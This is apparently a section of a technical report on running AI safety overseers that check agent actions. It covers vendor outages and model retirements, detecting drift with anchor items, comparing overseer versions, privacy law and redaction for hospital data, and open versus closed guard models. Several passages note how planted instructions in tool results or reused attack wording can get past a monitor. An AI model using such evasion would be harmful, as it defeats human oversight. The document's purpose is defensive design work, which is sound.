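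Using several clouds mainly protects against outages. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, its cloud partners lost access too, and Anthropic restored its own service before theirs. Buying Claude through Amazon would not satisfy the Pentagon either, since the software would still use Anthropic's model.

A second closed vendor is a stronger remedy, although users of Codex or Claude Code can't replace the built-in overseer with another vendor's model. The Pentagon's designation names only Anthropic, so a contractor could move its checks to OpenAI or Google. Regional bans are harder to avoid this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude China, for example. Governments can also act against several vendors at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An older model from the second vendor may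 therefore be a safer backup than its newest one.

The Hugging Face case leaves it unclear whether a second vendor helps with refusals. The company's first account refers to several providers, but the two closed models Fortune names are both Anthropic's. An operator can test this by sending both vendors the harmful material its overseer is likely to receive.

An open overseer is the only one of these remedies that helps with all five events. Hugging Face recommends having a capable local model "vetted and ready before an incident". For an overseer, that means the operator needs to keep the weights on its own disks, reserve hardware that can run them, rewrite the policy so that the model applies it correctly, and test the model on real items before depending on it.

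The example organisation could test the open overseer each month for about $10 in GPU time, at the rental price assumed earlier. It would submit all 700 requests that the frontier overseer denied and a random 5% of those it approved. That is about 4,300 requests, which would take less than five hours at four seconds each. People would still have to examine the cases where the two overseers disagreed, but the organisation would know roughly how much protection it would lose by switching. If the open overseer caught only half of all unsafe requests, about 250 would have got through during the 19 days without Fable 5, instead of 490 with no check.

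The law can restrict open overseers too. SiliconANGLE reports that in 2025 the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would still run after such a listing, but a customer or regulator might object to its use. A defence contractor would be wiser to prepare an open overseer from a developer its customer already accepts, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, even if a Chinese model scored somewhat better.

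## What happens when the vendor changes the model behind the overseer?

When a vendor replaces a model, the service often keeps running, so the operator still receives verdicts, but from a different model. The new overseer may allow a letter that the old one would have blocked, even though the operator hasn't changed its policy or software. No error appears to trigger the queues and backups that help during an outage.

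### How verdicts change under the same name

The most likely cause of a change is an alias, a name that the vendor assigns to whichever version it currently prefers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An overseer requested by that name would have changed four times in five months. OpenAI recommends its other models over "chat-latest" for production use. Codex's "codex-auto-review" also works like an alias, since OpenAI decides which model it refers to.

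Exact version names are safer, but Google sometimes redirects those too. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and announced on 8 October that requests for that model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 2025, it redirected a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro even though the preview's name included its release date.

A vendor can also alter a model without replacing it. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made both worse at understanding images. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An overseer that checks screenshots before an agent clicks could have given different verdicts after the fix.

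A vendor can also change the filters around a model, as with Fable 5's June classifier, or the information the model receives, as with Claude Code's overseer after Apollo Research's tests. An operator who had pinned either model would still have seen different verdicts.

It can be hard for users to tell whether a vendor has changed a model. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a developer reports that scores for short audio clips became less consistent, although the settings had been the same since 15 April. The developer asks whether Google swapped the model between 6 July and 6 August. But the developer compared similar clips rather than identical ones, so the recordings could be the cause.

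### How long a version lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*, and lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually about a year after release.

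Google has recently given much less warning on its Gemini API. The table's dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

| Model | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | What the old name then returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | An error |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | An error |
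| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | An error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | Verdicts from Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | Verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash |

OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 get three months instead of six. Vendors can also change their promises. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page gave a general minimum of six months. On 18 September, Google said that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, but 45 days later it announced the end of 2.5 Pro.

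If the vendor redirects a retired model name to another model, the checks continue with a different checker. On Google Cloud, a retired name typically returns an error instead, according to Google's *model versions*, so retiring the same Gemini model can have different effects depending on where the operator buys it. An error is visible, but a safety layer that fails open would let everything through from the retirement date.

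If the example organisation uses Gemini 4 Argon, its verdicts will come from Gemini 4 Carbon starting on 15 December. The price per token is the same, but Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens for reasoning, which raises costs and slows answers. A check with a five-second limit might start timing out.

Claude Code users can choose an exact Claude model as overseer, but only until Anthropic retires it. On Anthropic's own platforms, the earliest retirement date is 17 February 2027 for Sonnet 4.6 and 30 June 2027 for Sonnet 5, the current default. Anthropic measured its 83% recall on real overeager actions with Sonnet 4.6, so that result may soon describe a model that customers can't use. Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October, and Anthropic could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

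Operators may also miss the notice. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API but tells cloud customers to look up their dates, and Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. It may also sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a retired model, which is unnecessary with a downloaded model because it has no retirement date.

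### Did the overseer change, or the work?

Suppose the share of actions that the overseer blocks rises from 1% to 1.5% in a week. The working model may have started to propose worse actions, or the overseer may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed a way to tell these two causes apart. Li's judges score the quality of answers, not their safety, but the problem is the same.

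The method uses anchors, which are stored items that people have already scored. After every few live items, the software gives the judge one anchor to score again. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

One odd score proves little, so Li adds up the evidence as a series of bets. A stake starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by:

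1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. This formula detects a stricter judge, and with the sign reversed it detects a more lenient one. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the judge becomes stricter and the gap falls by 0.1, a λ of 1 multiplies the stake by 1.1 at each anchor, so the stake passes 100 after 49 anchors.

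In Li's test on chatbot answers, the judge scored five qualities, such as helpfulness. Each quality had two stakes, one for each direction, so the total risk of a false alarm across all ten was at most 10%, however long the monitoring ran. Li compared this with the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, which raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong.

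A second monitor checks the live scores for a fall in quality. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the alarm to the watched system. If the anchors trigger an alarm before this monitor does, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the alarm to the judge. It does the same when both the judge and the system have changed, because a changed judge's scores are poor evidence about the system.

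Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, in runs of 1,200 items. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. At item 300, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave it a stricter prompt, or artificially lowered its scores.

| Change to the judge | Effect on average scores (0 to 1) | Correctly blamed on the judge: answers | Correctly blamed on the judge: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaces it | Mostly 0.02–0.07 higher | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
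| Stricter prompt, same model | Mostly 0.04–0.15 lower for answers, 0.10–0.23 lower for summaries | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Artificial shift | 0.25 lower | 60 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

The method never attributed the change in scores to the system when Gemini 3.5 Flash became the judge, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the second monitor reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is the harder test, and it moved scores further than the new model did. This suggests that a vendor's edit to an overseer's instructions can matter as much as a new model version.

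These results depend on having enough anchors. Li used 200, with one check for every five live items. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 items, the method detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers, and under the artificial shift it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60. Even with 200 anchors, it detected only 41 of 60 real declines in answer quality.

The example organisation sends its overseer about 100 requests an hour. Adding one anchor for every five requests would mean 14,400 more reviews a month, which would cost $410 at Gemini 4 Neon's price. Li's method typically detected the new model after about 500 live items, which this organisation would reach in five hours. Detection might take longer for a safety check, because an allow-or-block verdict carries less information than a score. Li notes that the anchors are less sensitive to a change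 that affects only one topic.

### Comparing two versions case by case

When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average correctness score moved by less than 0.01, but 30% of the individual scores changed. An operator deciding whether to accept a new overseer therefore needs to compare individual verdicts.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual framework for deploying language models, propose a simple measure for this. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in a fixed test set on which two versions choose different outcomes:

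disagreement rate = cases with different verdicts ÷ all cases

Suppose an operator reruns 1,000 stored cases on the new version and 30 verdicts change. The new version allows 22 cases that the old version blocked and blocks eight that the old version allowed. The two versions disagree on 3% of cases, but the block rate falls by only 1.4 percentage points. If 15 verdicts had changed in each direction, the block rate would have stayed the same.

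Whether the new version is better depends on which cases changed. Suppose the old version blocked 285 of the unsafe cases and 35 of the safe ones:

| Version | Block rate | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 32.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| New, if all 30 changes are corrections | 30.6% | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| New, if it newly misses 9 unsafe cases and newly catches 3 | 30.6% | 93.0% | 3.9% |
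| New, if all 30 changes are mistakes | 30.6% | 87.7% | 6.1% |

The three possible new versions have the same block rate and disagreement rate, so only people who read the 30 cases can tell the versions apart.

Some verdicts may change by chance, since a model can answer the same request differently twice. The operator can measure this by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 25 cases, 30 changes between versions are not surprising. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6% of the time, so the new version is probably more lenient.

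The disagreement rate also misses changes in the overseer's explanations because, as Abbas and colleagues note, it can't detect a difference in content when the outcome stays the same. Codex passes the reasons for a denial to the working agent, so a correct block with a misleading reason could misdirect the agent.

If the new version misses none of the 300 unsafe cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, because an overseer that misses 1% would pass such a test about one time in 20. For the example organisation, which has up to 780 unsafe requests a month, a 1% miss rate would mean up to about eight misses a month. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, the organisation would need to test about 3,000 unsafe cases with no misses.

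If the operator takes its unsafe test cases only from the old overseer's denials, the old version has caught all of them by definition, and the new one can at best match it. The set would also contain none of the dangers that the old version missed.

### A routine for accepting a new version

An operator that controls which version it uses could do the following:

1. Request an exact version, and record its name and the policy text with every verdict.
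2. Keep a fixed set of labelled cases, including past incidents, deliberate attacks and approved requests that people later judged unsafe. Add a second set of recent cases, as Abbas and colleagues recommend.
3. Decide what would count as failure before seeing any results. The hospital might reject a version that newly allows any letter to the wrong patient, even if its overall recall is higher.
4. Run the old version twice and the new one once. At 2.85 cents a review, this costs about $86 for 1,000 cases.
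5. Have people read every case on which the verdict changed. At two minutes each, 30 cases take an hour.
6. Let the new version judge live requests for a week while the old one still decides. For the example organisation, this means 16,800 extra reviews, or about $479.
7. Switch over, keep the old version available until it retires, and continue to send anchors.

The tests should use the same software as the live system, because the interface can change along with the model. For example, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the replacement for Opus 4.5. A model's "temperature" controls how random its answers are, and many operators set it to zero for more consistent verdicts. Newer Claude models reject that setting, so these operators would get errors instead of verdicts if they changed only the model's name.

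If the new version fails, the operator can revise the policy and test again, preferably on cases it did not use for the revision. It can also send more requests to people or try another vendor's model. Sixty days is enough time for this, but the 14 days that Google gave for Argon leave only a week after the live comparison.

Codex users can't follow most of this routine, because they can't keep the old reviewer while they test its replacement. They can rerun stored requests and compare the new verdicts with the old ones, but only after the change. Claude Code users have more control if they choose an exact model and turn off Anthropic's server-side review.

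### When an update is better than a pinned model

An update can make the overseer much better. Out of every 1,000 Apollo attacks, Anthropic's strengthened version of Claude Code's check caught roughly 68 that the old version had missed, and missed roughly 18 that the old version had caught. An operator who rejected any update that missed attacks the old version caught would have rejected this one.

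Freezing the overseer also helps attackers, because wording that gets past it once will probably keep working until the operator changes something.

Even without an attacker, a pinned model can become less accurate as the cases change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and a local copy of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. The judges rated online-shop chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. In each run of 500 conversation turns, the mix of good and bad behaviour changed abruptly after turn 214. Li's anchors would not have detected this shift, because the judge models stayed the same.

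Kleinkop and colleagues recalibrated the judges by rewriting their prompts at six scheduled times, using recent cases that people had rated. The table gives the typical error on a five-point scale for three of the combinations on one type of run.

| Judge and what the rewriting changed | Before the shift | Just after | After the next rewrite | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, scoring rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
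| Local Gemma 4, scoring rubric | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Local Gemma 4, rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

One local judge's error tripled even though its weights never changed. Earlier rewriting of its prompt may have contributed by fitting the prompt too closely to the first set of cases. Just after the shift, the judge did 11% worse than it would have with its original prompt, but by the end it did 39% better. All twelve combinations of judge and method finished ahead of the original prompt, but most did not regain the full advantage they had before the shift.

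When Kleinkop and colleagues rewrote GPT-5.4 nano's rubric as soon as its average error over 20 cases reached 0.4, its error over the whole run was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But they had a human rating for every case immediately, and few operators would have that.

An operator with a pinned local overseer can get some of that benefit by regularly checking a sample of the overseer's decisions. If the example organisation had people check all 700 denials and 700 randomly chosen approvals each month, at 30 seconds each, the work would take about 12 hours. The results would show whether the false alarm rate was rising and supply fresh cases for the next revision. They would be weaker evidence about missed dangers, because at most about 1% of approvals are unsafe, so the sample would contain only a few unsafe ones.

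## What if the text under review may not be sent to an outside vendor?

An operator may not be allowed to send the overseer the text it needs to review, even if the overseer is running, affordable and unchanged. An organisation that runs a model locally to keep its data in-house may be unable to share even one message. The overseer often needs more than one, because whether an action is safe depends on who asked for it and what happened before.

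### What the overseer has to read

Take the doctor who asks the hospital's local model to send a patient's scan results to her new physician. An overseer for that letter could need all of the following:

| Material | What it helps the overseer decide | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's request | Whether anyone authorised the letter | The patient's name and her change of physician |
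| The proposed email | Whether the content and recipient fit the request | Diagnosis, scan results, addresses |
| Earlier tool calls | Whether the model opened the right record | Record numbers, search terms, file names |
| Results of those calls | Whether a planted instruction led to the email | Whole pages of the record, perhaps other patients' too |
| The hospital's policy | What the hospital permits | Partner clinics and internal systems |

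Tool call results are usually the largest and most sensitive part of the text under review. OpenAI sends the relevant ones to Codex's overseer, while Anthropic removes them before the text goes to Claude Code's. Anthropic's design exposes less, but the diagnosis in the hospital's email would still go to the vendor, because the text of the email is part of the tool call that would send it.

### What the law allows

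The main privacy laws allow a hospital to use an outside overseer under certain conditions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is normally a "processor", which handles it on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the vendor to the hospital's documented instructions and bars it from bringing in other companies without the hospital's permission. Article 9 gives health data extra protection. Article 5 limits the data to what the purpose requires, so a hospital would struggle to justify sending a whole record when the letter would be enough.

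Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. A transfer generally needs either a European Commission decision that the destination protects the data adequately, or safeguards such as standard contract terms. The Commission adopted such a decision for participating American companies in July 2023. The EU's top court struck down the two previous decisions, in 2015 and 2020, so it would be unwise to build a safety layer that depends on the current one.

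Retention raises a further difficulty because a vendor that keeps prompts to look for misuse of its service is arguably pursuing its own purpose. Under Article 28, a processor that sets its own purposes counts as a controller for that part of the work. The GDPR lets a vendor store personal data on proper legal grounds. Willing's (2026) claim in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it explains why a hospital's lawyers might object.

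The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any vendor that handles patient records for it. The rule also limits most disclosures to the minimum necessary, but it exempts disclosures to another provider for treatment, so the hospital may send the new physician the full scan. Sending the same scan to an overseer is probably not treatment, so the hospital may have to send only what the overseer needs to check the letter.

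The rules for classified information are stricter. American contractors may process it only on systems that the government has authorised for that purpose, which excludes ordinary commercial APIs. Some classified networks also have no outside connection, so they cannot send requests to a vendor even if the contract allows it.

### How long vendors keep the text

For everyone else, much depends on what the vendor stores. The terms in autumn 2026 were roughly these:

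| Service | What the vendor keeps | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Most content for up to 30 days | With approval; not for batches, stored files or OpenAI's evaluation tool |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | All content for at least 30 days | Temporary option on Fable for eligible customers |
| Other Claude models on Anthropic's API | Depends on the customer's agreement | With approval; not for batches, stored files or code execution |
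| Gemini on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days; cached data for up to 24 hours | Depends on the contract and settings; not with Google Search or Maps |
| Claude Fable and newer GPT models on Google Cloud | All content for up to 30 days | Only if the model's developer approves |

OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and its Moderation API stores no data by default. But OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models after written notice. It may then store the content in encrypted form, without human review, unless the law requires otherwise. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the content its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

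Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company treats its most capable models differently because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so the safeguards need a stored window of traffic. The 30-day retention rule began with Fable 5 in June 2026 and led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use, according to Willing. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable for their own internal applications, as a stopgap that it may change or withdraw. Without that arrangement, an organisation with zero retention gets an error when it requests a Fable model, so an operator in that position that upgraded its overseer to Fable without checking would receive errors instead of verdicts.

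Customers with a negotiated Google Cloud agreement are exempt by default from the 90-day logging of suspicious Gemini prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For other customers, Google employees may also read those prompts. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the settings to change. Caching is on by default, and the example organisation could lose the discount that halved its bill if it turned caching off completely. It can instead keep the cache in memory and turn off only the copy on disk. If the overseer uses Google Search, Google keeps its queries in logs for up to three days, and no setting prevents that.

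An operator that needs zero data retention also can't use some of the cheap ways to run an overseer. Anthropic's half-price batch processing, for example, stores requests for 29 days. The operator could still rerun its test cases one at a time at full price.

Even zero retention has exceptions, and an overseer is unusually likely to fall under them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep text for up to two years if its systems flag a session for violating its usage policy. The attack commands that make a vendor's filter refuse a request could also get the session flagged. If Anthropic flagged 360 of the example organisation's requests a month and kept each for two years, it would eventually hold about 8,600. OpenAI likewise keeps images for human review if its scanner flags them as possible child abuse, which could affect a hospital that sends clinical photographs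 of children.

Where the vendor processes the text is separate from how long it keeps the text. OpenAI can both store and process content in the United States or in Europe. It can also store content in the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan, but may process that content elsewhere. Regional service adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026, or $137 on a monthly bill of $1,368.

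### Health data and Claude Code's gateway rule

A hospital in the United States also has to use a setup that its agreement with the vendor covers. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists the covered setups. The hospital's own safety layer can call Claude through a "HIPAA-ready" API account, which can use Fable models. An ordinary API account without zero retention is not covered. Anthropic's agreement doesn't cover Claude bought through a cloud provider, so the hospital would need to ask that provider about coverage.

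Claude Code needs either zero retention or a special HIPAA configuration. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* states that sessions through a gateway are not eligible for that configuration. This affects operators that send all their AI traffic through one gateway to log it or to divide it between local and closed models. Anthropic warns that turning off some features by hand doesn't make a session eligible. That leaves zero retention, and the hospital should get written confirmation from Anthropic that it covers sessions behind a gateway. The rule concerns Claude Code, so it doesn't stop the hospital's own safety layer from using the HIPAA-ready API.

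Coverage can also fail because of the schema that operators often use to set the format of the overseer's answer. Anthropic caches schemas separately, without the protection it gives to messages, and forbids patient information in them. A schema that listed the patient's approved recipients by name, so that the overseer could pick one, could break this rule even if the letter was fully protected.

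### When a court overrides the deletion date

A vendor's promise to delete data normally has an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 that exception applied to a large share of OpenAI's customers. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep chats that might serve as evidence. In January, the magistrate judge refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so without an order. On 13 May, an order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

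Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a district judge refused on 26 June to reconsider the order. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the order covered ordinary API customers and most ChatGPT plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving data from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

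The order ran for 136 days. In that time, OpenAI would have preserved about 326,000 reviews from an organisation sending 72,000 a month on its default terms, even though the organisation had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI kept the material in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. A court can also order a vendor to hand logs over. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), though these were not necessarily logs saved under the 2025 order.

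Zero retention remained effective because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve, so it is much stronger protection than a promise to delete text after 30 days. But it limits only what the vendor keeps, and an operator that is not allowed to disclose the text at all needs a different solution.

### Removing personal details first

The obvious solution seems to be redaction, in which local software replaces names, addresses and record numbers before the text leaves the building. HIPAA gives hospitals a reason to do this, because its rules stop applying once a hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier and does not know that the rest could identify the patient. The list includes names, email addresses and all dates more precise than a year.

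Redaction goes wrong when the verdict depends on one of those details. Suppose the doctor asks the model to send Maria Keller's scan to her new physician, Dr Anna Weber. The model picks the wrong entry from the address book and prepares the email for Dr Andreas Weber, the company doctor at Keller's employer. He has no right to see the scan. What the overseer can do about it depends on what the hospital sends:

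| Version | What the overseer reads | Can it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Request names Anna Weber; email goes to Andreas Weber at the employer | Yes |
| Names removed | Request names [PERSON]; email goes to [EMAIL] | No |
| Consistent labels | Request names PERSON-2; email goes to PERSON-3 | Yes |
| Extracted facts | "Recipient is the physician named in the request: no" | Yes, but so could a fixed rule |

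With the names removed, a letter to the right Weber and a letter to the wrong one become the same text, so even a perfect model can't tell them apart. If 10 of 1,000 such letters are going to the wrong person, an overseer that allows them all misses those 10, and one that blocks them all also stops the 990 correct letters. An overseer that blocked 30% at random would have 30% recall and a 30% false alarm rate.

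Consistent labels preserve the distinction because the software gives each person one label and uses it everywhere. The key stays inside the hospital. But the software must distinguish the two Webers first. If it matches them on "A. Weber", it gives both the same label, and the overseer can't see the mistake. Labels also don't restore other missing facts, so an overseer given only the year can't detect that the patient's consent expired last week.

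Text in which labels replace names may still count as personal data under European law. The EU's top court ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that this can depend on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people concerned. Mentioning a rare disease and a small town might be enough to identify someone.

Redaction software also misses some identifiers. If it removes 99% of them and each review contains 20, at least one gets through in about 18% of reviews (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming misses are independent. For the example organisation, that is about 13,000 reviews a month.

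No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how redaction changes an overseer's recall or false alarm rate. In the closest test, Anthropic sent only tool calls, which reduced misses but increased false alarms. Anthropic removed whole categories of text rather than names, so the result might not apply to redacting names. Still, it suggests that an operator should check for extra false alarms as well as extra misses.

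The hospital can use fictional cases to measure how redaction affects the overseer's verdicts without exposing real patients. It could write 1,000 cases, half of them with a wrong recipient, an expired consent or another patient's results, and send each one to the overseer both in full and redacted. At 2.85 cents a review, the 2,000 reviews would cost $57. Cases where the verdict changed would show which details the redaction software needs to preserve in some form.

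### Sending facts instead of text

The hospital could instead keep the letter and send the overseer a short list of facts about it, such as the type of document, whether the recipient works outside the hospital and whether a valid consent is on file. This exposes far less than sending redacted text would. The facts can also be more reliable than the overseer's own reading of the letter, since software can take them straight from the hospital's database.

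The overseer can then judge only what the extraction program looks for. A list built to catch wrong recipients would omit a second patient's results pasted into the covering note. Extraction therefore limits recall, as does a local check placed in front of the overseer. If the list captured the decisive fact in 80% of unsafe cases, recall could not exceed 80%.

A summary written by a local model covers more but is less reliable. If the working model writes it, the summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding that led to the bad action. A planted instruction could also cause the model to leave out the suspicious part. Using a separate local model would help, though the same instruction could mislead it too. A free-text summary can also identify a patient without naming her.

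The hospital has less need for a frontier model to read the list of facts when the list is better. For example, a fixed rule can stop the email if the list includes "Recipient is the physician named in the request: no". An outside overseer is still useful when several facts look harmless separately but suspicious together, such as a new recipient, an unusually large attachment and a request at three in the morning.

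### Bringing the closed model to the data

Running the overseer where the text is held would avoid these losses. Its verdicts should be as good as before if it is the same version and receives the same full text.

One option is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hospital's software first requests a signed statement from the remote machine identifying the program it has loaded. It checks the signature against the chipmaker's key and sends the encrypted text only if the program is the expected one. The vendor can then run the model without its staff seeing the letter. The hospital still has to trust the chipmaker and the program. The text also still leaves the building, so this method can't be used on a disconnected network.

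The vendors' newest privacy products change where the logs are kept and who may read them, but the model still runs on machines outside the customer's building. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests while the stored content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a signal about the kind of activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which alerts go to the customer's own staff and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills for storage.

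The same is true of Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway*. The operator hosts the gateway and can route requests through its own cloud provider, for instance to keep data in a particular region, but the text still goes to that provider.

The most protective option is to run a closed model on the customer's own premises. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in a customer's data centre, even with no outside connection. For a classified network, this may be the only way to use a closed checker, provided that the government has authorised the installation. The operator no longer depends on the vendor's uptime but still depends on its licence. The installed version may also be older than the one in the public cloud, and so possibly a weaker checker.

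It would also be expensive for one hospital. If the overseer needed eight of the $30,000 GPUs assumed earlier, the hardware alone would cost about $6,700 a month over three years, more than three times the example organisation's bill for Gemini 4 Neon.

### Keeping the check inside

The remaining option is to run an open-weight model as the checker on the operator's own hardware. It can read the full letter, the record and the address book without any of the contracts described above, and developers have built local judges for material as private as mental-health conversations. But the open model may miss problems that the frontier model would have caught.

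An operator can limit that loss by using the local overseer only for restricted items and sending the rest to the frontier one. Suppose half of the example organisation's 780 unsafe requests involve restricted data, and the local overseer has 80% recall compared with 90% for the frontier overseer. Sending everything to the frontier overseer would let 78 unsafe requests through each month. Splitting the work would let 117 through, 78 of them from the restricted half. Mistakes in that half are also likely to do the most harm, because only those requests can expose restricted data such as a patient's record.

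Splitting also lets an attacker choose the weaker check, because a malicious request that mentions a patient's name would not reach the frontier overseer. The hospital could have a staff member who is already allowed to read the record check restricted items that are hard to undo, such as an email to a new outside address. Nothing would need to be redacted for that person, who would see at once that Andreas Weber is not the patient's physician.

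## How do open overseers compare with closed ones before any extra training?

It depends on what the overseer has to judge. Small open guard models can match closed general-purpose models at spotting harmful text. Both kinds do poorly at applying an operator's own policy. One very large open model judged an agent's actions about as well as a closed frontier model released a month later, while small open models and ordinary guard models did much worse. None of these tests included the strongest open or closed models available in December 2026.

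All the comparisons below use models as their developers released them. The operator writes a policy and an instruction but trains nothing.

### What makes a comparison fair

To be compared fairly, two overseers have to judge the same items under the same written policy. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, which sets rules for publishing guard models' scores, treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset version, mapping of labels to safe or unsafe, metric, blocking threshold and test software. It also marks scores from models whose developers trained on the test data.

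The choice of test items can change a result a lot. XSTest and OR-Bench both use harmless requests that look dangerous. According to Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI's open guard model of that name wrongly blocked 10% of these requests in XSTest and 44% in OR-Bench.

Recall means little without the false alarm rate. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guard model called AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe items but also blocked 73.5% of safe ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, caught 22.2% of unsafe items and blocked 1.1% of safe ones.

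Many papers combine the two kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked items that are unsafe. It falls when unsafe items are rare, because false alarms then outnumber correct blocks, and F1 falls with it. The table shows this for one hypothetical overseer with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Items it judges | Unsafe share | Precision | F1 |
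|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests | 44% | 94% | 92% |
| ToxicChat, real messages to a chatbot | 7% | 58% | 70% |
| The example organisation's 72,000 requests | 1.1% | 16% | 28% |

An overseer with an F1 of 70% on one dataset may be as good as one with an F1 of 92% on another. F1 is useful for ranking models on the same items, but an operator planning a deployment needs to know recall and the false alarm rate.

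Results should also be reported separately for each task, because an overseer can be good at catching one kind of problem and useless at catching another. If the hospital's model drafts a letter that threatens a patient, the text itself is harmful. A letter to a clinic that has no agreement with the hospital breaks only the hospital's own policy. A polite and accurate letter to the wrong Dr Weber looks harmless until the overseer compares the recipient with the doctor's request.

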